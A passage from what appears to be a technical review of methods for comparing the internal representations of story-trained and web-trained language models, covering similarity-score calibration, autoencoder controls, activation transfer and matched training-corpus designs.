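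If it does no better, the cause could still be either the stories or the size of the network. Testing a web-trained model of the same size would help to tell which. If that model has the feature, a network of that size can learn it, and the stories become the better explanation. If it doesn't, the network may be too small for the concept, or it may have used its limited capacity on the many other subjects that web text covers.

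## Checking what a similarity score means

A CKA of 0.6 between the activations of a story-trained model and a web-trained model is hard to interpret on its own. Unrelated activations can score 0.6 if there are too few inputs, and two copies of one model trained from different random seeds might score only 0.65. The researcher therefore needs a lower reference, the score expected without the kind of agreement in question, and an upper reference, the score of two models that differ only by chance.

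### Building a lower reference

The simplest lower reference comes from shuffled pairings. The researcher matches model A's activation for each passage with model B's activation for a randomly chosen passage, then recalculates the score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić turn this into a correction that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the passages 200 to 500 times, sort the shuffled scores together with the real score *s*, and take the value 95% of the way up the list as a threshold *t*. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

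max(0, (*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*))

If the real score is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2. A real score at or below the threshold becomes 0.

Tokens from one story share most of their context, so shuffling them individually treats them as independent and sets the threshold too low. Gröger and his co-authors recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data like this. A researcher could take the same number of tokens from every story and swap whole stories, so that the tenth token of one story is paired with the tenth token of another. The threshold then includes any agreement that comes only from a token's position.

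Two models given the same text will easily score higher than shuffled pairings, because both represent "dog" differently from "the". A word-identity baseline is stricter because it shuffles only among occurrences of the same token, pairing model A's activation for "dog" in one story with model B's activation for "dog" in another. If the score barely falls, the similarity comes mainly from the current word rather than its context. Tokens that occur only once have to be left out because they have no other occurrence to pair with.

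A third lower reference is an untrained control. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made several kinds for the Pythia models. One used Pythia's released weights from before training. The others replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, which keeps the weights at a realistic scale. Some of these kept the trained embeddings, which makes the control stricter because embeddings already contain learned associations between words. If two trained models score no higher than two such controls, the score gives no evidence that the learned layers contribute to the similarity.

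### Building an upper reference

The upper reference comes from pairs of models that differ only in random seed. Training each model with two seeds gives one score for the story-trained pair, one for the web-trained pair, and four for the pairs with one model of each kind.

The two seed scores may differ. Suppose CKA is 0.90 between the story-trained seeds and 0.60 between the web-trained seeds. CKA is a cosine, so if the random differences between seeds are unrelated, the highest score to expect from a mixed pair is roughly

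√(0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.73

A mixed score of 0.70 would therefore be close to the maximum, although it is far below 0.90. If the lower reference were 0.40, it would be about 90% of the way from there to the upper reference.

No one has released two copies of GPT-2 small trained from different random seeds, but GPT-Neo small can stand in for the second copy. GPT-2 small and GPT-Neo small differ in more than their seeds, so their similarity score is probably lower than the real upper reference, which is the score two such copies would get.

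For matched features, the upper reference is the match rate between autoencoders trained on the same model. That rate is often low, so Paulo and Belrose (2025) conclude in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that an autoencoder's dictionary is a useful way to break down activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. A count of shared features therefore depends on the two dictionaries as well as the two models.

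### How pooled text misleads

Mixing stories with web pages can produce a nearly perfect score for models that agree on very little else. Consider two models of width 2 and four passages:

| Passage | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Story 1 | (10, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Story 2 | (10, −1) | (10, −1) |
| Web page 1 | (−10, 1) | (−10, −1) |
| Web page 2 | (−10, −1) | (−10, 1) |

Linear CKA is 160,000/160,016, or 0.9999. Nearly all of this comes from the first coordinate, which only separates stories from web pages. Subtracting each text type's average leaves the second coordinate, which has the same sign in both models for the stories and opposite signs for the web pages. The contributions from the two text types cancel out, so CKA drops to 0.

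Other measures have the same problem. The Procrustes score for the original activations is 0.99. Neighbour overlap with *k* = 1 is 1, the maximum, because each passage's nearest neighbour in both models is the other passage of the same type.

An ordinary shuffle also fails to reveal the problem. With many passages, it would pair stories with web pages about half the time and produce scores near zero, so 0.9999 would look like overwhelming evidence of similarity. Shuffling only within each text type exposes the problem, because every such arrangement of the four passages scores at least 0.9999, which makes the calibrated score 0.

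Any other property that both models represent strongly, such as whether a token is punctuation, can have the same effect. Researchers can look for such properties by checking which inputs lie at the two ends of each model's largest directions.

### Few inputs, wide models and many layers

The CKA that unrelated activations reach by chance depends on the widths of the models as well as the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs and random activations, the expected CKA between two unrelated models of width 768 is about 0.43. If one of them had width 128 instead, it would be about 0.22. A researcher who compared a small and a large SimpleStories model with GPT-2 small could therefore conclude that the larger one is more similar to it, even if the higher score came only from the larger model's width. For real activations, shuffling measures this effect directly.

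Width also inflates scores when the similarity is real. Suppose two models have a true CKA of 0.25, spread evenly over 768 dimensions. The expected score is about 0.63 with 768 inputs and 0.32 with 7,680. Neighbour overlap is much less vulnerable, because its expected value for *n* inputs and unrelated models is

*k* / (*n* − 1)

whatever their width.

Searching for the best pair of layers also biases the score upward. If the scores for the 48 pairs in TinyStories-33M and GPT-2 small were independent and normally distributed, the highest would on average be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. Replacing GPT-2 small with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, would give 192 pairs and raise this to about 2.7. The actual bias is smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, but a deeper model still tends to get a higher best score because it has more layers to compare.

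To correct for searching for the highest-scoring pair of layers, Gröger and his co-authors apply the same shuffle to every layer, search all the pairs again and record the highest score. They repeat this to set a threshold for the highest score. Correcting each pair separately and then choosing the best one still leaves the score somewhat inflated. On an old graphics card, 200 shuffles added only 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA.

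A small sample may also help explain the odd result in Cárdenas Piepereit's study from August 2026, in which untrained copies of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 had a much higher CKA than the trained models. The Procrustes score was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.95 compared with 0.11 to 0.12 for the trained ones. Very large coordinates could explain the trained models' low scores, but the concept set also contained at most 48 words, in 12 pairs of related words and 12 pairs of synonyms. With 48 inputs and about 800 dimensions, unrelated random activations have an expected CKA of about 0.94, so the untrained models' CKA of about 0.81 may not be evidence of similarity.

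### Whether convergence survives calibration

These biases matter most for the hypothesis that models grow more alike as they become more capable, since more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper. Gröger and his co-authors repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison with 204 pairs, each with a vision model and a language model. They used 1,024 images with matching text, and the widest models had eight times as many dimensions as there were examples. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability.

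| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The researchers conclude that the trend towards overall convergence largely disappears. They found that more capable models still agree more on which items are neighbours, but found no such agreement on the distances between those neighbours. They call their revised claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 is weaker evidence of a trend, but it doesn't prove there is none.

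A reply from September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and considers only which items are related, while CKA covers all the items and depends on how similar they are. To separate these differences, the researchers built a minimum spanning tree for each model, which connects all the items using the smallest total length of links, and counted the links that the two trees shared. This measure covers the whole set but ignores distances once the trees are built.

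After the same calibration, tree overlap also generally increased with capability. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968 across the 204 pairs. The trend weakens when the measures also require similar distances, so the researchers argue that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those items are.

The tree may be less global than this suggests. It always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the total, which could account for much of the 0.968. The two groups still agree on the main point, that evidence for convergence is strong for neighbours and weak for distances. A researcher who tests a series of story-trained and web-trained models for convergence should calibrate every score before looking for a trend.

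### Features from untrained networks

Counts of shared features also need a lower reference point, because an autoencoder can find readable features in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on trained and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A larger language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, based on passages that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples activated the feature.

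Trained and randomised networks had similar scores for many models and layers. A further control, which gave a token a new random embedding every time it appeared, scored close to chance. The randomised networks' features therefore depended on each word having a consistent embedding. Many of these features responded to a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small", which makes them easy to describe.

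To tell such features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens:

*H* = −Σ *q*ₜ log *q*ₜ

Here *q*ₜ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token *t*. A feature that is active only on "dog" has an entropy *H* of 0, while one equally active on "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cow" has an entropy of log 4, or about 1.39. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks but tended to stay low in the randomised ones. High entropy alone does not show that a network was trained, because the control with changing embeddings also had high entropy. Only the trained networks had features with both high entropy and accurate descriptions.

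Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In one, description scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. In the other, autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. In Heap and colleagues' own results, the gap was also larger for the smallest Pythia models. Description scores may therefore be more informative for story-trained models than for large ones, but this needs to be checked with a random-network control.

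Much of the apparent overlap between a story-trained model and GPT-2 could come from features that respond to a single word. If 2,000 features match and 1,500 of them are of this kind, only the other 500 suggest that the models learned to use context in similar ways. Matching features between untrained versions of both models would be a useful control. Lan and colleagues' randomised control is different because they matched a random network with a trained one.

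The autoencoder also needs a control. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed some of an autoencoder's weights at random values, or kept its feature directions close to their random starting points, and trained the rest on a real language model. These restricted autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on how well descriptions fitted their features (0.87 against 0.90) and how precisely the features could edit the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). A researcher could match features from restricted autoencoders in the same way as features from fully trained ones. If the match rate is just as high, it doesn't depend on the autoencoders having learned the right directions.

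Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best, TopK, recovered 43%. They mostly recovered the most common features. We may therefore learn little from a count of shared features about rare concepts, which are often the ones that web text adds.

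### From similarity to causal effects

Cárdenas Piepereit also tested, in two steps, whether one model can use another's activations. He first trained a small network to convert one model's middle-layer activations into another's. For each of 20 new questions, he checked whether the converted activation was closer to the target model's activation for that question than to its activations for the other 19. It was 45% to 50% of the time for three pairs among Qwen2, Phi-3 and Mistral, compared with 5% for guessing. Activations converted from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 matched the right question no more often than guessing would.

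In the second step, he inserted a converted activation into the target model at the end of the prompt "Answer:" and had the model generate 25 tokens. He then converted the generated text back into activations and checked which of the 20 questions they were closest to. As a control, he inserted the activation for a different question.

| Source and target | Correct activation inserted | Wrong activation inserted |
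|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3 | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral | 0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3 to Mistral | 0% | 3.3% |

Only the transfer from Qwen2 to Phi-3 had a significant effect, with a corrected *p*-value of 0.047. The 23.3% represents 7 of 30 attempts, with a confidence interval of 10% to 40%. The evidence is even weaker because the attempts used ten questions three times each, so they weren't fully independent. The generated text also didn't usually answer the question. For instance, when given the activation for a question about how many wheels a bicycle has, Phi-3 wrote about how many legs animals have.

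The failures with Mistral are also hard to interpret, because Mistral may be unable to use the converted activations, or inserting any activation at that point may have little effect. Inserting Mistral's own activation for the same question would distinguish these explanations and provide an upper reference for the test. A researcher who transfers activations between TinyStories-33M and GPT-2 small should include both this reference and the wrong-text control.

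### What a comparison should report

| What to report | Symptom if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Score for shuffled pairings, with whole stories kept together | The score keeps falling as the researcher adds more text |
| Number of inputs and width of each model | Wider models look more similar to every other model |
| How many layer pairs the researcher searched, and a correction for the search | Deeper models score higher, or the best pair does worse on new text |
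| Separate scores for stories and web pages | The score collapses after subtracting each text type's average |
| Word-identity baseline | Pairing the same word from different stories gives almost the same score |
| Untrained control for both models | Networks with random weights score as high as trained ones |
| Seed pairs for both models | Two copies of one model differ as much as the story-trained and web-trained models do |
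| Scores with and without very large coordinates | CKA and neighbour overlap rank the same pairs in opposite orders |
| Entropy of matched features, and matches between untrained networks | Most shared features respond to a single word |
| Match rate between autoencoders for the same model | The list of shared features changes when the researcher retrains the autoencoder |
| Effect of transferred activations, with wrong-text and own-activation controls | The activations match well, but inserting them doesn't change the output as expected |

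## Separating the effect of training data from other differences

TinyStories-33M and GPT-2 small differ in depth, attention and amount of training as well as in training text, and any of these differences could make their activations differ. To isolate the effect of the text, a researcher needs models that match in everything except the text, with several random seeds for each corpus.

### Comparing within and between corpora

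If *W*ᴬ is the average similarity between seeds trained on corpus A, *W*ᴮ is the same for corpus B, and *M* is the average similarity of mixed pairs, the effect of the corpus is

(*W*ᴬ + *W*ᴮ)/2 − *M*

Five seeds per corpus give 10 pairs of models within each corpus and 25 mixed pairs. These 45 scores aren't independent, because each model appears in nine of them. A safer test reassigns the corpus labels among the ten models in every possible way and checks how often the effect is at least as large as with the real labels. Six models can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so three seeds per corpus can't produce a *p*-value below 0.1. Four seeds allow 35 splits and a lowest *p*-value of 0.03, and five allow 126 splits and 0.008. Three seeds per corpus are therefore enough for a rough estimate of the effect, but this test needs at least four to reach the conventional 0.05 threshold.

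### Why the amount of training can't match in every way

Two models can have the same amount of training in the sense of equal steps, equal passes through the corpus or equal loss. If each step processes *b* tokens and the corpus has *D* tokens, then after *s* steps

passes = *s* · *b* / *D*

Two models can train for the same number of steps and the same number of passes over their data only if their corpora are the same size. A researcher can shorten the larger corpus to match, but the losses will still differ because web text is harder to predict. Equal losses wouldn't mean much anyway, because a loss of 2.5 might be poor for stories but excellent for web pages.

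The practical solution is to save checkpoints during training and compare the models twice, once at equal steps and once at equal loss on neutral text, such as controlled sentences. A conclusion that holds in both comparisons doesn't depend on whether the models are matched by steps or by loss.

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Quattoni (2025) show in *Domain Pre-training Impact on Representations* that the choice can matter a great deal. They trained new copies of BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, from scratch on seven small corpora, such as movie reviews, tweets and medical abstracts. They compared these copies with the released BERT, which learned from 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. To measure how useful each model's activations were, they trained simple classifiers on the activations with 100 to 1,000 labelled examples and combined the results into one score.

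On movie reviews, the released BERT scored 81.4. A copy trained only on 18 million words of reviews scored 61.6 after 20 passes, 61.7 after 40 and 84.1 after 80. The narrow corpus therefore looks far worse than the broad one after 40 passes but slightly better after 80. The number of passes mattered less on tweets and Wikipedia discussion comments, where doubling it raised the score by less than two points.

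The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the text, because the released BERT had far more training. It also measures how useful the models are for classifying reviews, and two models can be equally useful while having quite different activations. TinyStories-33M went through its corpus about 20 times, so its activations may differ from those of a model trained on the same stories once.

### Parra's comparison of stories and code

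Parra's 25 GPT-2 small models, five for each of five corpora, are the closest existing example of a matched design for studying activations. Parra wanted to know whether models trained on code learn an abstract structure that helps predict people's brain responses to language. The C, assembly and machine-code corpora contain the same 2.8 million functions in three forms, so comparing them keeps the programs fixed, but the Python files are an unrelated collection. Parra built the shared tokenizer from a 50-megabyte sample of each corpus and trained every model for up to 30,517 steps of 16,384 tokens.

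| Training corpus | Tokens in training set | Passes | CKA between seeds, layers 5–12 | Highest number of effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 416 million | 1.2 | 0.90 | 26 |
| Python | 72 million | 6.8 | 0.71 | 41 |
| C | 491 million | 1.0 | 0.81 | 30 |
| Assembly | 1.38 billion | 0.35 | 0.69 | 19 |
| Machine code | 808 million | 0.61 | 0.86 | 3 |
| None (random weights) | – | 0 | 0.67 | 83 |

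The last column estimates how many directions carry substantial variance. If *λ*₁, *λ*₂, … are the variances along a layer's principal directions, the number of effective dimensions is

(*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + …)² / (*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + …)

Two directions with equal variance give 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give only 1.2.

From the fifth layer onwards (blocks 4 to 11 in Parra's numbering), the TinyStories models' CKA with each other was about 0.39 higher than their CKA with the code models. A mixed pair, with one model from each group, therefore scored about 0.51 on average, which is lower than the score for two untrained networks. Part of the 0.39 difference arises because the code models are less similar to each other than the TinyStories models are. The rough upper limit for a mixed pair is the geometric mean of the two within-corpus scores, which averages 0.83 over the four code corpora. The mixed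 pairs fall about 0.32 below this limit, which is still enough to show that the corpus has a strong effect.

The same calculation for C and assembly gives an expected score of 0.75, but the actual score was 0.62. The form of the text therefore seems to affect the activations even when the underlying programs are the same, although the C models also made almost three times as many passes. Python and machine code scored only 0.23, so two kinds of code can differ more than stories and code do on average.

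In the first layer, the gap between the TinyStories models' agreement with each other and with the code models was only 0.06. This is weak evidence that early layers are similar whatever the corpus, because the first-layer activations of every trained model had fewer than four effective dimensions on these sentences, and activations this simple can easily have a high CKA.

As noted earlier, the machine-code models have this problem in every layer. A within-corpus score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of effective dimensions.

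The main weakness of the design is that the number of passes over the corpus ranged from 0.35 to 6.8, while the number of training steps was the same for every corpus. Bringing assembly up to the 1.2 passes of TinyStories would have taken about 100,000 steps. Each assembly model trained on a random sample of roughly a third of the corpus, so most of the functions one model trained on were not in the other's training data, which could have lowered their agreement. The number of passes can't explain the whole ranking, though, since the Python models made the most passes and agreed with each other less than the TinyStories, C or machine-code models did. The Python corpus was even more repetitive than 6.8 passes suggests, because 64% of its files were exact duplicates.

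The five models trained on each corpus differed in slightly more than their random seed. One trained on text without markers between documents, and the other four on text with markers. A researcher repeating the study should use the same format for all five, because this difference adds to the variation that is supposed to come only from the seed.

### What Parra's interventions add

The study's remaining experiments changed the training text or the trained models. Parra scored them by how well the activations predicted brain responses, not by CKA between models, so the results apply to only one use of the activations. On the main set of 243 sentences, the average correlation with brain responses was 0.122 for the TinyStories models, 0.069 for the code models and 0.064 for untrained networks. The TinyStories models clearly outperformed the code models on two of the four groups of brain recordings,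 but not on the other two.

Replacing the content words in TinyStories with invented ones, as described earlier, hardly affected the score. Each word was always replaced by the same invented word, so the word frequencies, the grammar and the patterns of which words occur together stayed the same. Two further changes disturbed those patterns: shuffling the words within each sentence lowered the score by 0.004, and exchanging content words for others of the same part of speech lowered it by 0.007. Neither drop was statistically detectable with three seeds. With both changes, the score was still 0.096, compared with 0.107 for the original text. A model trained on shuffled sentences can't have learned normal English word order, so this score evidently misses much of what a model can learn from the stories.

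Next, Parra copied layers from a TinyStories model into models trained on code and tested the activations in the tenth layer. When Parra replaced all twelve layers but kept the code models' embeddings, the scores of the Python, C and machine-code models stayed near 0.07, and the assembly model's score fell to −0.01. When Parra also copied the TinyStories embeddings, replacing the first four layers was enough to reach the TinyStories model's own score of 0.114.

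The layers therefore depend on the embeddings they trained with, as expected, since separately trained models use different coordinates. Parra didn't use a stitching layer to convert between them, so a failed transplant doesn't show whether the code embeddings lack the necessary information or just have it in the wrong coordinates.

In the last experiment, Parra froze everything in the code-trained models except the embeddings, then briefly retrained those on either TinyStories or the model's own code corpus. Retraining on TinyStories raised the average score by 0.028, roughly half the gap to the TinyStories models, compared with 0.002 for retraining on code. The comparison covers only one model per code corpus. GPT-2 uses the same weights for its embeddings and its final predictions, so the retraining changed both.

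A researcher could easily adapt this experiment by retraining only the embeddings of a story-trained model on web text and measuring whether its activations become more like those of a matched web-trained model. If much of the difference disappeared, the two models' layers would have more in common than the original score suggested.

None of Parra's models were trained on web text. Web pages have far more in common with children's stories than machine code does, so the gap of 0.39 can't be used to estimate the gap between story-trained and web-trained models. There appears to be no published study that aligns the activations of a story-trained model with those of a matched web-trained one, so all the evidence about that comparison is indirect.

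Filling this gap would take little computing time. Parra reports 10 to 11 hours of training on one A40 graphics processor for comparable runs of 500 million tokens. At that rate, training five models on stories and five on web text would take a little over four days, plus time to tokenize the text. Only one of Parra's five TinyStories models is public, and their tokenizer's training text included no web pages, which limits how much time reusing them would save.

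### Adding a second language

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, tested a smaller difference in training data than the one between stories and code. They compared a model trained on English with one trained on English plus a second language. This is similar to comparing a model trained on stories with one trained on a web corpus that contains stories along with much other text.

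The researchers trained 40 models with 310 million parameters, using the same architecture, tokenizer, training settings and source of English text. Each bilingual model trained for 1,500 steps on English and 1,500 on one of eight other languages, such as Chinese, Dutch or Persian. An English-only model can match either the 1,500 English steps or the 3,000 total steps but not both, so the researchers made both comparisons. They made each one both with the same English documents for the two models and with separate documents.

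To compare a pair of models, they fitted a Procrustes rotation on 3,000 common English words, then tested 1,000 other concepts along 50 contrasts, such as white versus red. If *u* is a vector of length 1 that points from "white" to "red", the position of a concept with activation *x* is *x* · *u*. For each contrast, the disagreement between the models is the average over all concepts of

|*x*ᴬ · *u*ᴬ − *x*ᴮ · *u*ᴮ|

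The researchers then subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models with different seeds.

| What the two models have in common | Disagreement between English-only seeds | Median excess, same documents | Median excess, separate documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of English steps | 2.26 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total number of steps | 3.20 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The bilingual and English-only models disagreed by more than the seed average in all 32 comparisons, and on average the excess was largest in the middle layers. The excess remained when the models had the same amount of English and when they had the same total training, so neither factor alone can explain it.

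However, the effect is small. It adds 7% to 8% to the disagreement between seeds when the amount of English is equal, and 10% to 17% when total training is equal. A second measure, based on each concept's 25 nearest neighbours, averaged 0.772 between English-only seeds and 0.787 between bilingual and English-only models. The evidence is also weaker than 32 independent comparisons would provide. Each bilingual condition has one seed, and the baseline comes from three pairs of English-only models. The comparisons for different languages also appear to use the same English-only reference models, so one unusual reference model could affect many of them.

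Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that two models can match on familiar words after alignment and still place new concepts differently. Both results are real, but the second doesn't depend on the alignment, because the measure behind it compares distances and angles inside each model. Rotating a concept and its contrast direction together doesn't change *x* · *u*, which explains why two different rotations gave exactly the same average excess of 0.386.

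The excess is about 14% of the difference between seeds for activations in the layers and about 11% for embeddings. The researchers also emphasise that the absolute excess was much larger for the layers (0.386) than for the embeddings (0.014), but activations in the layers are on a larger scale and differ roughly 20 times as much between seeds.

The representations of a hundred common physical words, such as those for body parts, moved at least as much as those of the main set of concepts, from areas such as religion, food and family. The second language therefore changed the representation of English in general, not just of culturally specific ideas. Training on broad web text could likewise change how a model represents "dog" and "hand", as well as add new concepts. If that effect were as small as the second language's, a researcher who trained with only one seed per corpus would probably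 miss it.

### Shared documents and shared kinds of text

Two samples from one corpus may contain different documents. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of small GPT-style models on equal amounts of text and varied how much of it the two models shared, from none to all. One experiment used only text by Shakespeare. In another, each model trained on up to three corpora, and the researchers varied how many the two models had in common. They fitted a straight line to the CKA scores in each experiment.

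| What the models share | Test text | CKA with no overlap | CKA with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages of Shakespeare | Shakespeare | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Passages of Shakespeare | TinyStories | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Passages of Shakespeare | WikiText | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Whole corpora | Corpora that both models trained on | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Whole corpora | Corpora that neither model trained on | 0.58 | 1.00 |

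Training on different passages by the same author lowered scores by at most 0.07. For models trained on TinyStories, the plotted scores on stories were all close to 0.97 however much their training data overlapped, so the choice of stories made little difference. Training on different corpora lowered scores much more, especially on text unfamiliar to both models. A researcher with a matched pair can therefore worry less about which documents are in each sample than about what kind of text they are.

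The values in the table come from fitted lines, and the scores vary widely around some of those lines. The 0.79 for common corpora is an extrapolation, since models with no shared corpora have no common text to test them on. The scores of 1.00 are suspiciously high, because models with different seeds rarely agree perfectly even when they train on the same text. The paper describes training model pairs with six seeds for text, which may mean that both models in a pair started from the same random weights. If so, the effect of sharing corpora would look larger than it is for independently trained models.

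The available corpora included TinyStories and Tiny-WebText, so some pairs may have contrasted stories with web-style text. But Li and colleagues report the scores only by degree of overlap, with no separate result for such a pair.

They also wanted to separate the effect of sharing data from that of sharing a task. Their text experiments can't do this because each corpus counts as a separate task. Instead, they used images of coloured shapes and digits, training both models on the same images but varying the labels. When one model learned the shape and the other the digit, the fitted CKA was about 0.01. When both learned shape, digit and colour, it was about 0.65. Story-trained and web-trained models both learn to predict the next token, so some of their similarity may come from this shared task.

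### Changing one property of the text at a time

A matched pair can show that the training text matters, but stories and web pages differ in at least six ways:

- **Vocabulary:** how many different words the text uses, and how rare they are.
- **Topic range:** how many subjects it covers.
- **Sentence form:** how long and grammatically complex its sentences are.
- **Document length:** how far a topic or character continues before the text ends.
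- **Repetition:** how often the same phrases, plots or whole documents recur.
- **Machine authorship:** whether a language model wrote it.

Testing every combination of two settings for each of six properties would take 64 corpora. A series that starts with TinyStories and changes one property at each step needs only seven.

| Corpus | Property that changes | Closest existing experiment |
|---|---|---|
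| 1. TinyStories without duplicates | – | Models trained on the original corpus |
| 2. Children's stories with more varied plots and phrases | Repetition | SimpleStories, which also changed topics, story length and reading level |
| 3. The same stories with rarer words | Vocabulary | Machine-written stories for educated adults, which changed vocabulary and sentences together |
| 4. The same stories with longer, more complex sentences | Sentence form | The same adult stories |
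| 5. Machine-written passages on web topics, equally long | Topic range | None found |
| 6. Web passages by people on the same topics, equally long | Machine authorship | None found |
| 7. Complete web pages | Document length | None found |

Neither Finke and colleagues nor Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, who ran these experiments, aligned the models' activations. Their experiments cover both ends of the series and approximate some of the early steps, but we still don't know how topic range, authorship and document length affect activations.

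Some properties are hard to change separately. An article about mortgages needs words that a story about a kitten doesn't, so the fifth corpus can't have exactly the same vocabulary as the fourth, but the researcher can keep the overall mix of common and rare words the same. The same language model should write the first five corpora, including a new version of TinyStories, so that a change of author doesn't coincide with another change. All seven corpora should contain the same number of tokens and share a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of each.

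The researcher can compare each corpus with the next and judge the difference against the differences within seed pairs for both. Four seeds per corpus would require 28 models. At the speed Parra reports for GPT-2 small, training them all would take about 12 days on a single graphics processor, and smaller models would take less time.

If the researcher uses Procrustes distance, the distances for the individual steps add up to at least the distance between the first and last models. The sum can be much larger because one step may partly undo another and each step includes differences between seeds. It would therefore be wrong to report, for example, that vocabulary accounts for 30% of the difference between stories and web text.

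The order of the steps may also matter. Complex sentences might have a much larger effect when the texts cover law and medicine than when every text is about a child in a park. To check this, the researcher can repeat one step elsewhere in the series, for example by simplifying the sentences in the fifth corpus. If the effect is about the same size as it was for stories, the order probably matters little for that property.

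### What survives for TinyStories-33M and GPT-2 small

The released pair can support some conclusions even though it doesn't meet the conditions for a matched comparison. Suppose a regression from TinyStories-33M to GPT-2 small predicts which character is speaking in new stories much better than the shuffled, same-word and untrained controls. The two models differ in depth, attention and training text, but these differences could not have produced the agreement, so the result would still support the claim that both models represent the speaker. Their shared tokenizer might contribute to the agreement, so a careful researcher would repeat the test with a SimpleStories model, which uses a different tokenizer.

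TinyStories-33M couldn't have learned the meaning of a legal term that never occurs in its corpus, however many layers it had, so the training text is enough to explain why it lacks a feature for that term. If it also lacks a feature for doubtful claims, its smaller size might be the reason, so the training text isn't a sufficient explanation.

A low overall similarity score is weak evidence that training on stories has an effect, because differences in depth and amount of training could also lower it. The same applies to differences in which layer a feature appears in or how easy it is to interpret.

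A third model, trained on web text with the design and training settings of TinyStories-33M, would make the pair much more informative. To match the number of passes, the researcher would train it for about 20 passes through a sample of web text as large as TinyStories. It would differ from TinyStories-33M only in its training text, and from GPT-2 small mainly in depth and training procedure. Both four-layer models would need several seeds, so the researcher would also have to retrain TinyStories-33M. If the new model were no more similar to GPT-2 small than TinyStories-33M is, the stories would probably not be the main reason for the low score between the released models.
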